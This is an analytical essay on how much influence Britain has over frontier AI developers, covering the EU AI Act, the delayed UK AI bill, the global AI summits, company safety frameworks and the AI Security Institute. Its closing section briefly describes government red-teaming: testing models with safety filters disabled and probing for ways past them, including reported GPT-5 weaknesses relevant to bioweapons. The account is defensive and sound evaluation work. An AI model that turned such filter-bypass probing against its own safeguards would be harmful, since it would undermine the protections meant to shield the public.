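The EU hosts few frontier developers but has a very large market. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $100 billion, the maximum would be $3 billion, which is 3,000 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

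Market access works as a threat only while a company would rather comply than leave. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of £1 billion in Britain and £6 billion in the EU. (These figures are invented, but the EU does have about six and a half times Britain's population.) A government then demands a safeguard that slows down all the company's new models, wherever it sells them. The company will accept if the safeguard costs less than the profit it would lose by leaving:

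| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Britain alone demands it | The EU alone demands it | Both demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 million | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| £3 billion | Leaves | Complies | Complies |
| £6.5 billion | Leaves | Leaves | Complies |
| £10 billion | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

In this example, Britain on its own can enforce cheap safeguards but not expensive ones. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford to publish a safety framework, report incidents and pay for an audit, but delaying a flagship model for three months while competitors release theirs is expensive. British law could therefore do a fair amount for transparency, but it would struggle to make a developer delay a release.

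The example also shows why a British rule copied from the EU would be easy to enforce but might achieve little. A developer that already meets the European standard loses almost nothing by meeting an identical British one. Britain would add pressure only where a rule cost developers too much for the EU to impose it alone, as in the third row.

Even the EU's leverage doesn't protect it from American pressure. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* recalls that in January 2025 Trump called European fines on technology companies "a form of taxation". That July the European Commission was still keeping to its timetable for the AI Act despite calls to delay enforcement, Lewis Silkin reported. A year later the EU kept the Act but postponed its duties for AI systems in high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus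 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European companies had also asked for a delay, so the postponement can't be read simply as a concession to Washington.

### What British law can reach

Because Google DeepMind has offices in London, Parliament could require its British operation to report incidents, admit government testers and protect whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection might be the most useful of these, since researchers in London presumably know a good deal about how Google builds its models everywhere.

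Google's ownership limits the leverage Britain gains from having Google DeepMind in London. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the commitment the White House wanted from the company, whereas Burnham called Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, when he wanted to discuss the risks in November. Hassabis has great influence, but Google could move sensitive work out of London if British law became a serious burden. A law that covered only laboratories in Britain would also treat Google DeepMind more harshly than its rivals, in effect punishing it for having stayed.

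AI development can easily fall outside British law, even when the developer is British. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the London company Stability AI over the use of its pictures to train an image generator. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) recounts that by the time of the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of any training in Britain and had dropped that part of its claim. If British law could not reach the training of a British company's model, it is unlikely to reach a training run in Texas.

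Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told an audience at Labour's 2026 conference that it is "currently illegal" under the same copyright rules to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He said the country also lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), and had effectively banned it already. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that the minister was "overstating the position", Breese reports. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those who use other people's work without permission mainly risk a civil lawsuit. Even if Narayan were right about the law, such a ban would do little for safety, because the companies would train the same models elsewhere and sell them to British customers.

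Regulating what foreign companies sell in Britain is much more promising, and Britain already does it. The Online Safety Act, which sets duties for social media and search companies, allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, a higher percentage than the EU's limit for general-purpose AI. The digital services tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Both measures fall heavily on American companies, which still serve the British market. No obvious legal barrier prevents Parliament from imposing similar duties on companies that sell frontier models in Britain.

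### The British AI bill

Labour promised binding rules for frontier developers in its 2024 manifesto, and many people expected a bill in that July's King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws. Ministers pulled the bill from the speech at the last minute without giving a reason, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. The government still proposed binding measures during its first term, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

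By September 2024 UK officials were drafting an AI bill. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the bill was meant to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. It would also have required companies to hand over their models for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. The bill is the closest Britain has come to real authority over frontier developers, because testing there rests on voluntary agreements.

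Trump returned to office in January 2025, and on 24 February The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that ministers were holding back the bill while they sought to align with his administration. Ministers postponed it again in June, but The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025) gave a different explanation, that they now wanted a broader law covering copyright as well as safety.

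The change of prime minister in 2026 did not revive the bill. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties proportionate to risk. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The government answered the committee on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham told senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that there is still no timetable for a British law.

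The evidence that Washington caused the delay is weaker than the number of articles about it suggests. TechRepublic attributes the claim to anonymous Labour sources quoted by the Guardian. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* links the delay to a wish to avoid tariffs, but it refers to explanations in the media. Computing reports fears of an American backlash. These accounts may well come from the same few conversations, so they should not count as independent confirmations. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee, also suspected a connection with criticism from Vance and Musk, but she too was drawing an inference. None of these accounts identifies an American official who asked Britain to drop the bill.

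Trump cannot explain why ministers removed the bill from the King's Speech in July 2024, because Joe Biden was still president and his administration was supporting AI safety work. The bill was certainly difficult to draft. The Tony Blair Institute advised ministers not to rush, because nobody knew how best to test the models or which promises would work as legal requirements. Before the American election, it also recommended consistency with American and European rules where geopolitics allowed.

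The Guardian's source said ministers were reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI firms. This also supports the constraint argument, because a country that wants foreign developers to open offices and build data centres would have a motive to go easy on them even if the White House had no opinion about British law.

Washington probably contributed to the delay in 2025, mostly because British ministers guessed at its reaction. Its influence doesn't explain the 2024 decision and only partly explains the 2026 position. Burnham's own argument for waiting is that an international standard would give countries a common basis for their laws and spare companies a dozen conflicting ones. A developer would also find it harder to leave many markets than one.

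Waiting has drawbacks, however. The G20 summit at which Burnham hopes to reach an agreement is not until November 2027, and he has acknowledged that governments may need to start on safeguards sooner. Other governments have not waited for Britain. A British negotiator would also have a stronger case for independent checks on developers if Britain required them at home. For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, which they are free to decline.

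### The refusal to sign in Paris

The earliest public sign of dependence came in February 2025, two weeks before the Guardian first reported on the bill, when neither Britain nor the United States signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit. Sixty national governments, including China's, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union.

Britain and the United States stated different concerns. Britain said, according to the Law Gazette, that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with harder questions of national security. The American government gave no reasons, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he wanted to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime".

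There is reason to doubt that the British explanation was complete. Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute within the week, which fits Rachovitsa's view that Britain was turning towards American priorities. But a government that had organised the Bletchley summit around bioweapons and loss of control could also be expected to complain that the Paris statement was weak on security. The public evidence fits both explanations. Deciding between them would require knowing whether Britain would have signed if the United States had, which no published document shows.

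Britain and the United States together proposed a new name for the international network of AI safety institutes, and the other members rejected it. The United States then stayed away from the network's second and third joint testing exercises, but Britain took part and helped to lead both, so it was not simply following Washington.

Whatever the motive, refusing to sign hurt Britain diplomatically. China had signed and Britain was alone with the United States, an uncomfortable position for a country that would later offer itself as an honest broker.

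### The Tech Prosperity Deal and the price of disagreement

In September 2025, seven months after Paris, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum called the Tech Prosperity Deal. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes it as an informal agreement on nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI. The AI part covered joint research, exports of models and data centres, closer policy alignment and jointly developed standards. At the same time, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, announced a combined £31 billion of investment. Most of the £31 billion was for infrastructure, but the total was nearly four times the highest estimate of what British AI companies raised in 2025.

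The deal ran into trouble almost immediately over Britain's digital services tax, online safety rules and restrictions on American farm products. Companies have since abandoned some of their investment pledges. Talks restarted in early 2026, but without agreement on the tax or online safety.

These disputes show how Washington applies pressure when it has no legal authority. A company that earns £1 billion from British users pays only about £20 million in digital services tax. But the United States has threatened tariffs of 100% on countries that introduce such taxes, and tariffs fall on exporters who have nothing to do with search engines or social media. A British minister who defends the tax must therefore explain to manufacturers why their sales are at risk.

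Frontier AI rules may be especially exposed to this treatment. In February 2025 Trump warned in a memorandum that the United States would investigate taxes and regulations that "discriminate" against American companies, and respond with tariffs. Most frontier developers are American, so any rule that applies only to frontier developers will fall mostly on American companies, however neutral its wording. The same rule would look much less hostile if half the developers were British or French.

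Journalists have documented similar pressure on other technology policies. PoliticsHome's *UK Reprimanded Over Social Media Laws By US Diplomats* (2026) reported that American diplomats called British officials to a private meeting at the embassy on 14 September 2026 and criticised the Online Safety Act, the plan to ban under-16s from social media, and proposals to make public broadcasters more prominent online. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported that British diplomats had tried to reassure Trump officials in July, days before Burnham took office, that he would not target American technology firms.

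The embassy meeting is evidence of pressure, and the July reassurance is evidence that British officials worried about it. Neither report shows American pressure over frontier model testing or an AI safety bill. It is reasonable to infer, though not established, that ministers expect similar treatment if they legislate on frontier AI, since the companies and the possible tariffs would be much the same.

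Britain has also conceded less than one might expect. Its digital services tax has survived more than six years of American objections, including a threat of retaliation from the first Trump administration in 2020. Starmer's government nearly cut the tax in exchange for lower tariffs, and in August 2026 Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax. Campaigners fear it will be traded away, but reports at the time suggested that Britain would replace it only once there was an international alternative. The Online Safety Act also remains law. American diplomats spent an afternoon complaining about British rules, which suggests that the rules do affect American companies.

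The laws and company promises made in the United States in 2026 may make a modest British law safer to pass than it was in 2025. Washington would struggle to call an audit requirement discriminatory when Illinois has one and six companies have promised the president to hire auditors. A British bill that turned those promises into duties for models on sale in Britain would require little that the companies had not already agreed to, though it would still annoy an administration that wants the industry to regulate itself.

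### What closeness might buy

Defenders of Britain's approach can accept much of this and still argue that staying close to Washington is worth the concessions. Britain builds few frontier models, so it needs allies who will share both their models and intelligence about how criminals and hostile states are using such models. On this view, Britain would lose information that no other ally could supply if it quarrelled with the Americans over a statement or a bill.

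In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September 2026, Burnham announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. He also promised to use the G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump had told the assembly a few hours earlier that the United States rejected any global scheme to control the technology.

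The two leaders could evidently disagree about global rules and cooperate on defence on the same day, which counts against the fear that Washington will punish every disagreement. But Burnham gave no details of the partnership, so nobody outside government can tell whether it includes access to unreleased models, shared warnings about attacks, or only a plan for further talks. The partnership could make British officials better informed about frontier AI than those of almost any other country, but it would also give them more to lose if they argued with Washington.

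Closeness would count as a source of leadership only if it changed what the Americans or the companies do. Burnham's calls to Amodei and Hassabis show that the heads of leading laboratories will talk to a British prime minister. Two months earlier, Amodei had signed Trump's accord, which involved deadlines and auditors. Burnham asked for openness and offered him free expert help.

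## Whether the power to convene is real power: the Bletchley summit and what followed

A government with little influence over frontier developers can still invite them to a meeting, along with the governments that do have influence over them. Half of the reply to the constraint argument depends on this. Britain's convening power was tested most at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The later summits, chaired by other countries, show how much of that power Britain kept.

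### How a host gains influence

A summit's guest list determines which agreements are possible. A plan for testing new models, for example, needs the companies that build them and governments that can test them.

Once the host has picked a topic, each delegation has to work out a position before the meeting. If the topic is AI and bioweapons, a ministry that has never considered it must find someone who has. The host also gains influence by drafting the closing text. To remove a sentence, a delegation has to object, give a reason and use up goodwill it may want for another sentence, so a good deal of the draft survives because no delegation dislikes it enough to object.

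The influence a host gains from a summit fades quickly unless delegates still have work to do when they get home. The host can keep them working by setting a deadline, paying for a small staff or persuading another country to hold the next meeting.

Summit guests have power too, because they can stay away. A host who worries about attendance will choose a topic and a draft statement that the most important guests already like. The host can then appear to lead while only writing down what those guests wanted.

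### Who came to Bletchley Park

About 150 representatives attended the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The official guest list names 27 foreign governments, as well as companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Tencent. Half of the 40 industry organisations had their headquarters in the United States, UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reports.

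Few heads of government came. President Biden sent Vice President Kamala Harris, and Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only leader of another G7 country to join Sunak. During a visit to Washington that June, Sunak had asked Biden to back the summit, and Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) treated the request as a sign that Britain was the junior partner. Without American support, the American companies would have had less reason to come, and so would everyone who wanted to meet them.

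Many guests probably came to the Bletchley summit to meet one another. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and some of the ministers were the first in their countries to be responsible for digital policy. Cuéllar (2023), then president of the Carnegie Endowment, recalled in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that many of the ministers, executives and researchers were meeting for the first time. He thought the relationships they formed mattered about as much as the announcements.

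Some attendees thought the guest list was too narrow. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from Bangalore, asked why most of the campaigners and researchers came from Britain and the United States. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute complained of "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Perrigo (2023) reported both criticisms in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*.

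### How Britain included China, and where it stopped

Sunak's riskiest invitation was to China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, criticised it, and some members of Parliament asked whether a military rival should attend meetings about sensitive technology. Sunak argued that a serious strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

On the summit's first day, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. TIME reported that Wu used his speech to say that every nation had the right to develop and use AI, an apparent reference to the limits on chip exports that Washington had tightened two weeks earlier.

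The second day was more awkward. Britain described it as a meeting of "like-minded" representatives and did not list China among them. Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. But on 3 November the Chinese science ministry said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. A British spokesperson would not discuss which countries had taken part.

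China did not join the second day's agreement on testing models, and its ministry would not say why. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from that session, lists only ten countries and the EU. Cuéllar was wrong to write that Britain had persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign a joint commitment on testing before release, because none of the four is on that list.

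Sunak could still say he had proved wrong both the critics who opposed inviting China and those who said it would never sign anything. China did sign the general declaration, but the agreement that concerned the companies' work was among American allies and partners.

### What the declaration committed its signatories to

Before delegates arrived at the summit, Britain had defined the problem and obtained initial responses from companies. In September it published five objectives for the summit, and a week before the start it released a paper on the risks of frontier AI. It also encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to a government statement to the UK Parliament, and seven did so on 27 October.

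The guests still broadened the summit's agenda somewhat. Harris called for attention to the "full spectrum" of AI risks, including bias and discrimination, and Kak noticed that the scope had widened late in the preparations. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers fairness, privacy and deceptive content in its early paragraphs, then turns to Britain's chosen subject and warns that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident.

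The signatories agreed to identify the AI risks that concerned them all and to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. Each country would develop its own policies according to the level of risk, and the signatories accepted that these policies might differ. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. The declaration sets no limits on AI models and no penalties for governments that do not act.

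Participants also discussed harder proposals, which the chair's summary left for later summits. Some wanted to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law. Others suggested treating a model as dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, with "gates" it would have to pass before release. A third idea was for governments to test models early in training.

### What companies promised about testing

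Ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, took part in the testing agreement on the summit's second day. In the chair's summary, Britain called it an agreement to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The statement itself is worded more weakly. Participants recognised the importance of working together on testing and agreed that tests should take place before and after a model's release.

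One sentence in the statement matters a great deal for the constraint argument because it gives governments a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of those models were American, so the statement made the US government the main overseer, even though Britain hosted and chaired the summit. Other governments kept their right to protect their own citizens and could hope to receive the test results where it was safe to share them.

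Perrigo found that the companies' promise lacked detail. Sunak had already announced in June 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, and he did not explain how the November promise differed. He also did not say whether testers would receive a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or could only send it questions as a customer does.

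By April 2024, the companies' public promise to the prime minister looked weak. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico investigation which found that three of four major developers had not yet given British testers access to their models before release. Most of them seem to have faced no consequences for ignoring the promise in the first five months.

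### The American announcements

The United States made its own announcements about AI that week. Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. On the opening day, Harris gave a speech on AI at the American embassy in London, 50 miles away, and Raimondo told the delegates at Bletchley Park that the United States would create its own AI safety institute. Sunak had announced Britain's less than a week earlier.

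Bloomberg reported that Raimondo also told the summit that "we will compete as nations". Her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), is more conciliatory in tone. In it she says that countries must look for global solutions even as they compete, welcomes the British institute and promises a formal partnership with it.

Some people in Britain thought the Americans were trying to overshadow the summit. The Star's *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023) reported that Harris had invited research groups to a private event at the embassy, so some might have to leave Bletchley Park early. Anand Menon, who runs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the timing was "insensitive".

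Officials on both sides denied any quarrel. A British official said Washington had told London about its institute months before and had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said the two governments had worked closely together. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, told Perrigo, "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing," and Sunak said he was pleased to have the vice president's speech and the order in the same week.

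The denials are probably true as far as they go, but Harris's staff were more open about her aims, telling POLITICO that she wanted every country, including Britain, to follow the American approach. Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024) reprints the report, in which a White House official says, "You're picking up what we're putting down." The United States helped Britain bring participants to the summit, but also used it to claim the leading role for itself.

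In the same report, White House officials said Harris did not like to arrive at such events empty-handed. As early as June she was asking colleagues for a timetable, so that the executive order would be ready as soon as possible. The summit seems to have worked as a deadline for the American government. If so, although the Americans received much of the credit, Britain affected when they acted, which is one of the effects Young expected leaders to have.

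Nobody can say how large that effect was. The White House was going to issue an order anyway and, by the British official's own account, had been planning its institute for months. Cuéllar credits the summit with speeding up several other initiatives, including a G7 code of conduct and a UN panel of experts, but some of those were also well under way.

Analysts disagreed about what the week showed. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill (2023) said that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership. He still thought the results were near the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. But he doubted that Britain could lead a system of rules that included both the United States and China, and suggested that its influence might already have peaked.

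Cuéllar called the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough". His view deserves somewhat less weight because Carnegie staff had helped the British government with parts of the summit and had argued for several of its results. He also overstated how many governments had joined the testing plan. Cuéllar and Gill disagree less than it seems, since both admired what Britain had arranged in a short time, and Gill was mostly forecasting what would happen when other countries took over.

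A newspaper column carried by Today in the Markets predicted that Biden's executive order on AI would prove far more consequential than the "worthy but toothless" Bletchley declaration. The order had legal force and required some developers to report to the government on their most powerful models, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The scientific report and safety institute that came out of the British summit were both continuing at that point.

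### Seoul and the promises with a deadline

In April 2024, Britain and the United States signed an agreement between their AI safety institutes. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo called the agreement the culmination of her promise at Bletchley Park. South Korea held the second summit in May, with Britain as co-chair.

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the leaders who signed the main text. They represented the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan in 2023, so the inner group from the second day at Bletchley Park had become the main group. Ritchie and colleagues note that China did not sign, and no country from Africa or Latin America was in the group. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western governments and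 companies dominate AI rule-making and often sideline everyone else's priorities. The Seoul list fits that description fairly well, although it includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

Governments meeting in Seoul also formed an international network of AI safety institutes. The Biden administration hosted the network's first full meeting in San Francisco that November, according to GZERO Media's *National safety institutes — assemble!*.

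The company commitments were the Seoul summit's most important result. The signatories promised to assess risks, set thresholds for them and, in extreme cases, not develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This last promise was a voluntary version of the "gates" that participants at Bletchley Park had left for later. The companies also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The text is in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

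The number of signatories had grown from 16 to 20 by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Twelve of them had published a framework by November 2025. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The 12 include all the leading American developers, according to the list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models.

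The timing suggests that the deadline had an effect. Of the three companies that already had frameworks when the Seoul summit began, only Anthropic had published one before Bletchley. OpenAI followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The other nine came later, and more than half of the 12 appeared in 2025, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Companies acting only for their own reasons would be unlikely to finish their frameworks so close together, just as a diplomatic deadline arrived. Competition and the prospect of regulation may explain some of the timing, but the summits probably explain much of it.

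The contents are less impressive. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, checked the original 16 companies just after the deadline and found that most had not fully kept their promises. Meta and xAI were among those that fell short, although both had published something.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of which came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the paper acknowledges that this may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, it found the wording so vague that outsiders often could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that promises to stop at an "intolerable" level of risk is unlikely to be embarrassed for breaking that promise if nobody else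 knows where that level is.

### Paris, New Delhi and the next summit

The country that chairs a summit can change what the series is about. After Bletchley, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the American think tank CSIS, observed that Britain had enjoyed "considerable license" to design an agenda around its own goals, and that South Korea and France would soon have the same opportunity. France was already spending public money on its AI companies and treated openly released models as central to its strategy.

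France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The closing statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it.

Ministers in Seoul agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks and to prepare proposals in time for the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. Britain had helped to put them on the agenda, but it no longer had the chair and could not keep them there.

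India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its themes were people, planet and progress, and it gave development and access to AI far more attention than Britain's summit had in 2023. Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

| Summit | Host's name for it | United States signed the main text | Britain signed | China signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
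| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first summit had "safety" in its name. Gill was largely right about this part of Britain's influence, which declined within about 15 months. But Britain started a series that other governments wanted to continue, and the United States and China have both signed the main text at two of its four meetings. A forum where they sometimes sign the same document is useful, even when the document is mild.

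*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, discusses making the summit series more of an institution, with a clearer way of setting the agenda. Currently, each host largely starts again.

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain found a better way to make one of its ideas last. On the second day at Bletchley Park, the countries present agreed to support a report on what scientists know about frontier AI and its risks. As host, Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the report, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023). Experts from the participating countries would advise him, and Britain would provide the secretariat.

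An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before Paris. Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026, just before New Delhi. Bengio still chairs the report, and the British AI Security Institute still runs its secretariat.

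The report has continued through changes of governing party in the UK and the US, and through three summits whose hosts had other priorities, because it had staff, money and a publication date, which the thresholds lacked. None of these depended on who chaired the summits.

Gill compared the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. However, governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to reject the findings later. Bengio's writers decide for themselves what their report contains. This lets them keep up with a fast-moving technology, but because governments never agreed to the conclusions, they can ignore any they dislike.

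The report does not recommend policies, either. Its influence comes from giving officials in many countries the same account of the evidence, including officials whose governments could never produce such a study. In Young's terms this is intellectual leadership, but the ideas belong to Bengio and his co-authors, while Britain funds and organises the work.

The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit, now also tracks how earlier promises turned out. Its November 2025 update discusses the safety frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit. It also cites research showing that companies had kept some previous voluntary promises much better than others, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. The 2026 edition draws on METR's comparison of the frameworks and on the grades from Stelling and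 colleagues.

### Whether changing words changes anything

The most common complaint about Bletchley was that it produced only words. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the summit's results as "commonplace platitudes". That is a fair description of much of the declaration, which a government could sign without changing anything.

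The objection is weaker against the Seoul commitments, because they set a task and a deadline. Companies that had never explained how they would handle a dangerous model had to publish a framework for doing so. The Midas Project could criticise Meta and xAI in February 2025 only because both had promised to publish theirs by then. Most criticism of the frameworks, including the finding that they are vague, is possible only because the companies published them.

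Voluntary commitments can also become law elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly relies on these frameworks to hold companies to account. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish one. Britain and South Korea had spread the practice by asking companies to adopt it, and it then became a legal duty in California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters.

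California could have passed its law without any summit, since legislators could have copied Anthropic's policy, which was public by September 2023. But by the time they voted, all the leading American developers had a framework of some kind, which made it much harder for the industry to argue that writing one was impractical. Bengio had said at the time of the Seoul summit that the voluntary promise would need regulation behind it. That regulation came from governments with authority over the companies, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits had made it easier to write.

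## Whether technical expertise can make up for not having the companies

Britain's best source of influence over American AI companies may be its officials' knowledge of the companies' models. Most governments would rather not rely on the developers' word or on secret American assessments, but few can test a frontier model themselves. If Britain can, and shares the results, it gives other countries information they need.

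Leading through technical expertise would be what Young calls intellectual leadership. Britain keeps its knowledge when it shares it, and officials who learn about a danger from British tests will probably measure it the British way. But the testers need access to the models, and somebody has to act on what they find.

### What the AI Security Institute does

In 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting. Sunak recalled that the three men said the speed of progress had surprised even them.

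The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Its staff test leading models before release, brief ministers and allied governments, and study ways of making AI safer. It also has more than £15 million for research grants.

The institute's founders designed it "like a startup in the government" and hired from both the AI industry and the intelligence services. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led a team at OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, a former interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CEPA reports that the institute also recruited from DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and that this helped the companies trust it. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, attributes its success to early political support,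 money, good recruits and the freedom to get on with the work.

The institute's hiring from DeepMind complicates the argument that expertise can replace companies. London has many people who understand frontier models partly because a frontier laboratory has operated there since 2010. A country with no such laboratory could set up an institute with the same structure and still struggle to staff it.

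### The money

A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, called the institute the "best-funded, best-resourced" of its kind in the world. The latest Budget added £500 million, but that has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the institute. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of the £500 million would go to testing, but said it came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review.

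Even if the institute received all £700 million, which is a very generous assumption, the total would be less than DeepMind alone was spending each year in 2023, according to Verdict's comparison. American companies raised about 300 times that £700 million in private investment in 2025.

Not having the companies is less serious for the UK than it looks, because testing a model costs far less than building one. In its longest test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the institute made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). At a hypothetical price of £20 per million tokens, the test would cost at most £20,000. The difficult part is finding people who can design a test that a frontier model doesn't solve at once.

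### How testing before release works

Once a developer has given testers access to a model, the testers may want to know what it could help a determined criminal do. To find out, they give it access to the open internet and test it with some of its safety filters disabled, since a criminal might get round those filters.

Testers may also want to know how well the filters work, in which case they leave the filters on and try to get past them. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025.

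The AI Security Institute ran some of its early tests jointly with its American counterpart, including tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. CEPA counts more than 30 models tested and lists agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Access has improved greatly since April 2024, when most of the major developers had not kept their promise to give it early, and Britain achieved this without passing a law. Meta and xAI, which joined the testing agreement at Bletchley Park, are not on CEPA's list.

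The testing terms favour the companies. Developers can choose whether to submit each model. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer, ministers and the public, but they can't stop the release.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld the model from general release because the company considered it too dangerous. According to CEPA, the British institute was the only organisation outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, and it published its findings within a week.

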